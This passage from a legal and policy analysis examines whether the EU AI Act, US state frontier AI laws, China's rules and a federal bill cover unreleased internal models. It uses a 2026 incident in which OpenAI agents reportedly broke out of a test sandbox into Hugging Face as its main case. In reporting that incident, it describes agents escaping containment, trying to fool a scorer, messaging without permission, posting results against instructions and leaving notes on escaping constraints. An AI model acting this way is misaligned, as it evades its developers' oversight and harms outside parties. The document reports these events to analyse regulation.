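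*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests two tiers, one for models trained with more than 10^26 operations and one for models trained with more than perhaps 10^24 that have also had the extra training needed to benefit from large amounts of computation when they run. The lower tier would cover many more people, because 1,000 chips could reach 10^24 operations in 12 days. The paper also notes that many current methods of using extra computation stop helping after a certain point, so a developer could not expect an old model to match a new one's abilities just by running it with 100,000 times as much computation.

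Caputo (2025) argues that rules based on training compute depend on a way of developing AI that is coming to an end. Compute can still serve as a first filter, but a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations may also be dangerous, and regulators can't tell from compute alone whether it is.

### Testing what a model can do

Lawmakers could instead base the trigger on what a model can do, which is much more closely tied to the danger. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, wants Congress to have a federal AI standards body develop and maintain a capability-based definition.

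Companies already use capability thresholds voluntarily. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model's hacking ability had reached "critical" on the company's own scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September, OpenAI said Astra had reached that level but still planned a broad release, with the strongest hacking abilities limited at first to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI could not have determined from a training threshold which ability to restrict.

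But nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so a rule triggered only by capability does not cover the training period. Tests can also become too easy to measure further improvement. Anthropic was less confident about its assessment of Model 2 than about earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Testing is also hazardous. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a capability test that OpenAI ran with safeguards off because it wanted an accurate result. A law that required such tests without also requiring secure places to run them could make accidents more likely.

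### Covering the whole developer

A third option is to regulate large developers of the most advanced AI as organisations, rather than regulating particular models or their uses. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House science office and has since gone to work for OpenAI.

The July incident supports the idea, because much of what went wrong was organisational. Several models were involved, they shared the same infrastructure, and warnings reached staff who did not pass them on to the right people. METR also organised its review of the four companies by company. For risks from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, METR (2026) considers periodic reviews of this kind much more promising than judging one model at release. An organisation-wide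 rule also avoids arguments about whether a particular model is in "research" or "deployment", a distinction that *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identifies as a loophole.

The duties could include regular disclosure. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers report on their internal models' capabilities, uses, safety measures and governance. METR's experience suggests that disclosure would have to be compulsory to be reliable. Companies in its pilot could withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of their information, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were not solidly defensible or central to its assessment.

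Legislators would have to decide how to measure a developer's total activity. American laws partly use revenue, which is a market trigger. Spending on AI research or total AI compute would fit a hazard trigger better. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example would perform about 3 × 10^27 operations if they ran all year, over 30 times the usual threshold. A yearly total would also include distillation, fine-tuning and heavy internal use, so a developer could not avoid the trigger by splitting the work among smaller models.

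This approach covers the right companies and possibly a large government laboratory, but not a hobbyist who strips the safeguards from a published model. A law covering both would probably need a developer-wide rule for large organisations and a separate rule about publishing or modifying models found in tests to have dangerous abilities.

### Where the nuclear and pathogen comparison fails

A licence to possess powerful models would resemble reactor licences and the registration of dangerous pathogens. The comparison holds in one respect, since OpenAI's agents escaped from a laboratory and harmed a company that had no part in the experiment, as a pathogen might. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Transformer, compared the incident to a new aircraft crashing on bystanders during a test flight.

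But the danger of plutonium is a matter of physics and stays the same whoever holds it, while a model's danger depends heavily on its surroundings. OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 Sol to the public while a less restricted copy of the model was helping to break into Hugging Face. A model's danger also depends on the potential victims, since a model that can find flaws in a bank's software becomes less dangerous to the bank once the bank has fixed them. A list of dangerous models would therefore go out of date in a way that a list of dangerous bacteria does not.

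Dangerous AI abilities also don't stay scarce for long. Enriching uranium is still difficult more than 80 years after the first atomic bomb, but Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to match the abilities behind the July incident soon. A possession licence might give defenders half a year, which could help them fix software, but it would not stop the ability from spreading for long unless other countries adopted it and open-weight developers obeyed it.

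Potential victims also need the same technology. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked its requests. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. Vaccine laboratories need pathogens too, but these laboratories are few and can register, whereas almost any organisation with a website might need a model that can analyse attacks, and might need it on the day it is attacked.

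### Whether the danger lies in uses

Sceptics of hazard rules for models argue that the danger comes from how people use the models. They say that a model stored on a disk harms nobody, and that the same model can help a burglar or a locksmith. They want lawmakers to punish hacking and poisoning, set rules for risky applications such as medical diagnosis, and leave the underlying technology unregulated. Wang and colleagues' criticism of compute thresholds belongs to this tradition.

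The July incident partly supports the sceptics. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* separates what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted, which was a lot. OpenAI had removed the safeguards, given the models tasks that may have been impossible and continued after two warnings. Configuration errors explain the incidents at Anthropic and Meta even more directly. Sceptics can reasonably conclude that these were failures of containment, for which the law already has remedies. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states have told the company to preserve its documents.

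Those remedies come after the damage, though. They work well enough when the damage is stolen code and a week of repairs, but a court cannot compensate the victims of a disaster that kills thousands or bankrupts the defendant. Laws against misuse also assume that a person committed the misuse. American hacking law mainly punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and according to OpenAI, no human directed the intrusion.

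The sceptics' position is also compatible with a hazard trigger. Running a highly capable model with its safeguards off is a use, and lawmakers could regulate it in a company, a university or a government laboratory, whether or not anyone had bought the model. They would still have to define "highly capable", because otherwise a student experimenting with a small model would need the same secure facility as OpenAI. So even a law about uses would need a threshold for models, and would face the difficulties of measuring compute or capability.

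## General-purpose models as products

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law that regulates general-purpose models as products. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the original proposal covered only AI systems with a specific intended purpose, and lawmakers added rules for models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Because the new rules kept the vocabulary of product law, lawyers now disagree about how the Act applies to models that nobody sells.

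### What brings a model under the Act

Article 2(1) applies the Act to providers anywhere in the world that place an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, or put an AI system into service in the EU. Providers are those who develop AI and supply it under their own name. The article also covers "deployers", which are organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and foreign companies whose systems produce output used in the EU.

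Placing a system on the market requires a commercial supply, while putting it into service also covers a provider's own use. For example, a bank puts a system into service when it builds software to score loan applicants and uses it only in its own branches. Article 2(1) has no equivalent phrase for models, so on its wording alone, a model comes under the Act only when somebody places it on the market.

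The European Commission, which enforces the rules on models through its AI Office, takes a broad view of what counts as placing a model on the market. *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), the law firm Freshfields' summary of guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, lists examples: selling access over the internet, posting the weights in a public repository, copying them onto a customer's computers and building the model into a chatbot. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

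Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second would reach that threshold in about 28 hours, so it excludes most student projects but little else. A model that only transcribes speech does not count, even if it exceeds the threshold, because it cannot do a wide range of tasks.

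Someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification is significant, which the Commission assumes when it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier doesn't know that figure, the threshold for the most powerful models is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations, which would take a hobbyist with one high-end AI chip more than a century. Removing the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model takes a tiny fraction of that compute, so someone who does this and posts the result would almost never become a provider under the compute test, even if the posting were commercial.

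### The 10^25 line and the open-source exemptions

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A provider can try to rebut this by showing that its model is unusually harmless, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent. The Act's recitals, explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles, list hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and models that train other models among the dangers to consider.

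The presumption is close to a hazard trigger, since it depends on what a model might do to the public. But it is part of a law that normally applies to a provider once it sells or gives something away. One duty seems to start earlier. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can happen before training ends because developers book computing capacity well in advance. According to the recitals, early notice lets the AI Office anticipate a model's arrival on the market, so even this duty is based on the expectation that the model will be marketed.

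The main duties depend on a model's risk and on whether its provider has released it as open source:

| Duty | Ordinary model | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
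| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

To qualify as open source, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The provider must not make money from the model, for example by requiring payment or by offering it only on a platform that carries paid advertising. The Commission also disqualifies licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, so a provider that forbids commercial use of its free model has more paperwork than one that allows it.

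The Act separately exempts open-source AI systems, as opposed to models, unless they are high-risk, prohibited, or subject to its transparency rules, such as the requirement to tell people that they are talking to a machine.

Open models above the systemic-risk threshold carry the same safety duties as closed ones. There is a good reason for this, since a provider cannot recall published weights. But the duties apply only to those who publish in the course of a commercial activity, so a volunteer group that released an equally dangerous model could argue that it had placed nothing on the market. Few such groups could afford 10^25 operations today, though governments or philanthropists might pay for them.

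### Research on a model and research with a model

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on AI systems or models before they are placed on the market or put into service. This applies to work on an unfinished model, such as training a new chatbot. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models built and put into service only for scientific research, such as a finished model that scientists use to simulate how a fruit fly walks.

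Neither exclusion protects universities as fully as it appears to. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that adding a user interface to a model can turn it into an AI system, and that a demonstration on a research group's website may count as one. Recital 109, however, would exempt people who develop or use models for non-professional or scientific purposes from the duties on model providers, while encouraging them to comply voluntarily. Pistillo doubts that this recital can be taken literally, because a recital cannot widen an exemption that the articles define more narrowly.

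Companies have more to gain from calling their research "scientific", because Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which the Act exempts only until the result is on the market or in service. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo looks for definitions in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant.

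By analogy, a researcher who trains a small model with a deliberate flaw, to see whether safety training removes it, is doing science at laboratory scale. A company that uses its best model to make chips run more efficiently during the next training run is doing product research. The analogy helps with cases like these but not with those in between. Pistillo points out that the Large Hadron Collider is plainly science despite its enormous scale, and that EU privacy law counts privately funded work and technological development as scientific research. A method that company scientists discover out of curiosity may end up in the company's next product. If the research exclusion depended on purpose alone, a developer could describe almost any internal model as a scientific instrument.

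### The dispute over internal models

On the plain reading, the Act does not cover a general-purpose model that its developer uses only in-house. Article 2(1) mentions models only in connection with the market. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and under the recitals, providers' duties apply "once" a model is on the market. The Next Web adopted this reading in its coverage of the Hugging Face break-in.

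Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Since a company can put a system into service for its own use, a model could legally count as placed on the market without being supplied to anyone else. The recital makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should "always be subject" to the relevant duties.

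"Always" could mean that the exception for internal processes never applies to systemic-risk models, or only that these models stay under the Act's duties however they are marketed. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, supports the first meaning, because it makes the absence of systemic risk a condition of the exception. The 2025 guidelines are less direct. They count a model as marketed if its provider uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. The Commission's *General FAQ* repeats that formula. This wording leaves room for a company to argue that a powerful model used only for research affects nobody's rights and is not essential to anything the company sells.

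That argument gets weaker as developers rely more on their own models. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and that work is hard to call inessential to the company's products. A prototype that a few employees try for a month is a better candidate for the exception.

### The case for covering internal use

Pistillo makes the fullest case that the Act covers internal deployment. The argument begins with systems, because the definition of "putting into service" expressly includes a provider's own use. The definition of a deployer does not distinguish outside customers from the provider's own staff. The rule on foreign output could cover a company that runs an internal research system in California and sends the results to colleagues in Paris.

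Pistillo then extends the argument from systems to models. Model weights do nothing until someone connects them to software that feeds the model text, runs its code or gives it access to files. An internal model is useful mainly because its developer has made these connections, which make it part of an AI system. Once the company puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market under Recital 97. Pistillo finds this more persuasive than stretching "placing on the market" to include a company's use of a model in its own business. That alternative has some support in EU product guidance, but it would leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

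Pistillo also argues that if the Act covered internal systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, a company's modest in-house tools could be regulated while its most powerful ones were not. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarizes an earlier version of the argument, nevertheless treats the coverage of internal models as an open question and says they are "not obviously within the scope" of the Act. California's law, by contrast, expressly mentions internal use.

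Andrš (2026) took up the same question after the July incident in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. Andrš warns companies not to assume that the Act doesn't cover models they keep in-house, and considers the question especially important for AI systems that create new versions of themselves, because much of that work would happen before any release.

This argument is weak because it relies heavily on a recital. EU courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles, but a recital cannot contradict an article or add a duty that the articles don't contain. Pistillo uses that principle to limit the favorable treatment of researchers in Recital 109, and a developer could use it against Recital 97. Lawmakers included "putting into service" for systems but not for models in the same sentence of Article 2(1). They may have seen no need to include it for models, as Pistillo suggests, because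 they expected any model in use to be part of a system. They may also have meant to treat models differently from systems.

The wider reading fits the Act's safety aims better, and Recital 97 would have little point if it never applied to internal systems. But a company facing a fine could reasonably argue that a penalty should rest on clearer wording. Until the EU's Court of Justice rules, a careful developer would assume that the Act covers its strongest internal models, though the opposite assumption would not be obviously wrong.

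Under either reading, the own-use rule also requires use in the Union. A developer could avoid it by denying its European staff access to an internal model, which would leave only the less certain rule on foreign output. This limit makes sense for a law based on the EU's internal-market power in Article 114, but it is less suited to protecting against a model that can break into a European company's servers from a data centre in Texas.

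### Duties that reach back to training

Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them and reduce the risks. Despite the Act's market trigger, the Commission considers these duties to cover a model's whole life, starting with the first large pre-training run. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories must assess systemic risks throughout a model's life and may proceed with development or use only if they judge those risks acceptable.

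The Institute for Law & AI describes a view among some lawyers that the Act already binds a developer during training if it intends to sell the model in the EU, although the Commission cannot enforce the duties until the model is on sale. On this reading, the Act would cover much of the period between finishing a model and releasing it, including, for example, six weeks of internal use before sale.

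But the duties then depend on the developer's plans. Two companies could train equally dangerous models, and only the one that meant to sell its model would have to assess the risks during training. A company might also develop a model for internal research, decide a year later to market it, and learn that it should have documented its risk assessments throughout development.

Kwon and Casper, in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, largely accept Pistillo's reading of the Act's scope but still find that regulators would see too little. Much of the problem is that a company can change an internal system every day by training it on new data or giving it more tools, whereas an ordinary product has versions that a regulator can check one at a time. The Code requires a new assessment when there are reasonable grounds to believe such changes have materially undermined the earlier safety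 case. But the company decides whether that has happened, and a long series of small changes might never trigger a new assessment.

The Code also gives regulators less information about internal models. Signatories must send the AI Office a general description of their safety procedures, but a detailed report on a particular model and its test results is due when they place that model on the market. This is in tension with Recital 97, because if building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the detailed report should be due then too. Kwon and Casper instead expect the Office to see a company's policies and any serious incidents, but little else. The Office can demand more information, but it must first know that there is a reason to ask.

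### The Hugging Face break-in under both readings

Of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol is easier to classify. OpenAI released it on July 9, 2026, two days before the agents began breaking into Hugging Face's live systems. If that release included the EU, Sol was on the market there by then. Turning off its safeguards for the test did not take it outside the Act, because the Act requires providers to test such models aggressively.

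On a plain reading, the Act did not cover the unreleased prototype that did most of the hacking. The duties that span a model's whole life would not apply either, because they are limited to models that reach the market at some point.

On Pistillo's reading, the answer depends on details. The prototype ran as agents with tools, so it was part of an AI system. OpenAI described it as comparable in scale to Sol, so if Sol crossed the 10^25 threshold, the prototype probably did too. In that case, under the Commission's 2024 account, the exception for internal processes would not apply. OpenAI calling it a research prototype would not be enough to exclude it as a scientific instrument. The test had more to do with improving OpenAI's products than with science for its own sake, and a sandbox that had leaked for weeks was hardly controlled.

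OpenAI would have a stronger argument under Article 2(8), which excludes testing before a system goes into service, because the hacking happened during a test. But a small number of employees had already used the prototype for research, and if that use put it into service, the exclusion had ended before the break-in. Even the wide reading might not cover the prototype if all of those employees worked outside the EU and nobody in the EU used its output. So the reading most favourable to regulators still leaves it unclear whether the Act covers the main actor in the most serious incident to date.

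OpenAI did report the incident to the AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the most likely legal reason is Sol's involvement. A provider must report "relevant information" about serious incidents, and a report on Sol that left out the prototype, which caused most of the damage, would hardly meet that standard. On this view, OpenAI included the prototype only because a commercial product was also involved.

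The term "serious incident" was also hard to apply. The Act defines it for AI systems, as an event that leads to death or serious injury, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical objects here, and none were damaged. The Commission's guidelines address this by including serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, and the Code, which OpenAI signed, has a similar rule, but neither is binding law. The Institute argues that both should cover attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, partly because the guidelines' examples include a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment.

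OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, in May 2026, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The Institute suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. It proposes extending the reporting duty to internal models whose actions have a substantial foreseeable effect in the EU. This would be a hazard trigger, because it would depend on where the harm occurs rather than where the product is sold.

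### A model for selected partners

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. Under the AI Act, a model shared in this way is a product as soon as one of the partners is in the EU. The supply must be commercial but can be small, and the Commission's examples include copying a model onto a single customer's computers. The model is still a product if the developer chose its partners for security reasons or charged them nothing.

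Under both readings, therefore, the Act applies once a European partner has access. They differ on the preceding weeks, when Anthropic was using the model only internally. On the wide reading, the Act applied as soon as the company began using the model. On the plain reading, if the Act applied during those weeks, it did so only because the model was on its way to market. If there were no partner in the EU, the plain reading would exclude the model entirely.

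Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, a legal commentary, treats Anthropic's restrictions as the kind of precaution the Code recommends, such as staged access for vetted users. Anthropic has signed the Code. On a plain reading, though, the law gives developers a slightly perverse incentive. A company that shares a dangerous model with a few European hospitals so they can repair their software takes on the full set of safety duties, while a company that keeps an equally dangerous model to itself takes on none. Few developers would decide on that basis alone, but a safety regulator would want the opposite incentive.

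### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, it mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems and left the core requirements unchanged. It did not settle the argument over internal models.

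*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the powers that took effect on August 2. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros. Of these powers, restricting access most clearly comes from product law. It works well against a chatbot, which the Commission can order off the market, but the Commission cannot withdraw a model that was never supplied. For such a model, an order to change how the company runs an internal test would be more useful, but also harder to check.

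The AI Office first used its investigative powers on August 29. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports two groups of formal requests for information. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The questions covered protection against physical, human and AI-related threats. This is close to what went wrong in July, although Mondaq does not connect the two.

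The Office can make these requests without settling the dispute. A developer such as OpenAI already supplies models in the EU, so the Office can ask about the security of the computers that hold both its products and its prototypes. For now, the Office is regulating internal models indirectly, through companies that also sell to Europeans. This approach covers most of today's leading American developers, but it would miss a company or government laboratory that had developed a powerful model and never marketed anything in the EU.

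### China's public-service trigger

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, depend on a different kind of supply. In force since August 2023, they apply to anyone who uses the technology to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They expressly exclude companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. Regulators added this exclusion after consulting on a draft.

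The rules apply to services offered to the public, whether or not they are commercial. They cover a university's free public chatbot but not one that a company builds only for its own staff, however much money it saves. Providers must use lawful training data, keep illegal content out of their services and protect users' personal information. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm.

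The public-service trigger makes sense for these aims, because a government that wants to control what the public reads has little reason to worry about a model that only engineers can use. But the July incident involved no public service, so the measures would not have applied to a similar test in Beijing. Chinese laws on hacking and network security could have applied, but mostly after the damage was done.

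### Liability for defective software

Supplying a product also triggers product liability law, but this law compensates people after an injury instead of requiring precautions in advance. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of negligence. It also counts software, and therefore AI, as a product, which had long been disputed.

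The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Its recitals, which Pistillo quotes, generally treat non-profit organisations' supply of such software as non-commercial. The supply is commercial if the supplier charges for the software, or takes users' personal data for purposes beyond improving its security, compatibility or interoperability. Suppose volunteers publish a modified model and a company builds it into a paid medical chatbot that gives a patient dangerous advice. Under the Directive, the patient can claim against the company, even though the defect came from the volunteers, but not against the volunteers.

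This is a reasonable way to divide the cost of ordinary defects, because the company earns money from the chatbot and can insure itself. It would do little about large-scale danger. If a criminal used the volunteers' model to attack a hospital, there might be no commercial supplier for the victims to claim against. Hugging Face could not have claimed under the Directive either, because only individuals can, and the Directive does not cover damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes.

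## American frontier AI laws: safety duties tied to revenue

In the EU, the main duties on a general-purpose model begin when someone supplies it. Laws in California, New York and Illinois instead cover a developer once it begins training a model with more than 10^26 operations, even if it never sells the model, so this compute test is based on hazard. But most of the duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would keep the compute test and change the revenue test.

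### One definition in three states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, replaced a much broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning by the same developer counts towards the total. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year.

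Legislators wanted to prevent "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The risk can come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model, so even a model that has never left the company's computers can create it.

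The other two states, New York and Illinois, copied these definitions almost word for word. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, though Illinois gives developers until 2028 to meet some duties.

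New York's legislature first defined large developers by their spending. An earlier version of the bill from the New York State Senate required both more than 5 million dollars spent on computation for a single frontier model and more than 100 million on training frontier models altogether. The March amendments replaced that test with California's revenue line, which should make things easier for companies that operate in both states, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that legislators had raised California's line from 100 million to 500 million dollars as one of several concessions to the bill's opponents.

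Revenue from any source counts toward the threshold. A supermarket chain that trained a frontier model to plan its deliveries would be a large frontier developer even if it sold no AI. A laboratory that had raised 5 billion dollars from investors but sold nothing would not qualify. The threshold therefore measures the size of a business, and it acts as a market trigger mainly for companies whose only business is AI, since they must sell a lot of AI to cross it.

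### What the states require

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. It must describe how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer sends the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use.

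A frontier developer below the revenue line has fewer duties. It must report critical safety incidents, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and publish a short report when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to outsiders for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. In all three states, the main fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that hid an incident would be breaking the law without risking one of those fines.

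The internal-use duties are light even for large developers. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which sponsored SB 53, points out in Transformer that companies must publish their safety practices but that the practices don't have to meet any minimum standard. California's Office of Emergency Services has one AI adviser to read the quarterly summaries and no power to make a company change anything. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their internal assessments, but legislators agreed to keep them confidential, so the public can't find out what a developer has told the state about its unreleased models.

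New York gives its regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, somewhat more power. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the office can require further reports by regulation. A large developer must also file a statement naming its main owners before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. This filing requirement resembles the entry control that Congress once imposed on airlines, except that the office has no grounds to turn a company away.

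Illinois went furthest, requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Developers must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the framework requirements, including whether it follows its own plan, so a company could pass with a poor plan if it follows that plan faithfully.

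### Universities and governments

California's law has no exemption for universities. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models, along with Empire AI, a consortium that gives researchers shared computing power. A university in Boston that ran a frontier model on a computer in New York would not qualify for the exemption. Illinois has no university exemption, but its law covers only individuals and nongovernmental organisations, so it would probably cover Northwestern, a private university, but not the public University of Illinois.

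These differences hardly matter while no university can afford to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. If one did, the revenue threshold would give an odd result. A large private university with a hospital takes in billions of dollars from patients, students and donors, so under the plain wording of SB 53 it would be a large frontier developer with the full set of duties. A startup with little revenue would have only the lighter duties, even if it spent a hundred times as much on AI.

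All three laws mostly do not cover government laboratories. New York and Illinois define a "person" as a private individual or nongovernmental body. California does not define the word, so it is unclear whether its law covers the state's own agencies. All three exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from what counts as catastrophic risk, and SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The states could not have done much more about federal laboratories, because they generally cannot regulate federal operations without Congress's permission.

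### Whether the Hugging Face break-in was reportable

The state laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Mackenzie Arnold, an AI policy lawyer, argued that the break-in "seemingly" would not count as one under any of the three laws, Transformer reported. Only California's law was in force in July, but the three definitions match.

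Most of the incident categories clearly don't fit this case. Theft of a frontier model's weights, unauthorised access to them, and loss of control of a model count only if they cause death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk would have required more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage, and the known losses were far smaller. The injury condition, which suits factory machines better than programs that steal passwords, was another of the concessions in California. The Assembly committee notes that legislators there narrowed some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm.

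Developers must report one kind of incident even if nobody is injured. This is when a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. OpenAI could point out that its agents were taking a hacking test. A regulator could answer that the test was meant to elicit hacking, not deceiving OpenAI, and that the agents had tried to fool the automated scorer and had exchanged messages without permission. But it isn't clear that escaping from a sandbox is deceptive or that a test's scorer is a control. Arnold seems to be right, though a cautious company might have reported the incident anyway.

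Transformer describes another case from the same period that is harder to classify. An unreleased OpenAI model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, got onto the internet and posted them on the code-sharing site GitHub. Reuters also reported that an internal OpenAI model had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape the company's constraints. Those notes come closer to deceiving a developer than the GitHub incident does. OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident publicly at least ten weeks after it happened. The public can't tell whether the company told California sooner, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

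Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's announcement, but the federal bill would not have covered the break-in either. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year from being offered to others. This is a true market trigger because the revenue must come from the system itself, and OpenAI's prototype was never for sale. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, and the prototype's attack began in a test.

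### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026. The bill uses the states' 10^26 threshold and applies to any "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained or begun to train such a model. This link to commerce resembles the one Congress added to the school gun law after *Lopez*.

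The bill has three tiers. Developers in the higher tiers also owe the duties of the lower ones.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each released model; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published plan; yearly audit; registration; quarterly reports on internal use |
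| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

The states' revenue threshold comes to 1.5 billion dollars over three years, thirty times the bill's threshold for a large developer. The bill relies mainly on its spending test to limit who faces heavier duties. That test would keep a university with a hospital in the lowest tier, because its income is large but its AI spending is not. A developer must meet both thresholds, however, so a laboratory that had spent 8 billion dollars and earned 40 million would owe no more than the basic duties.

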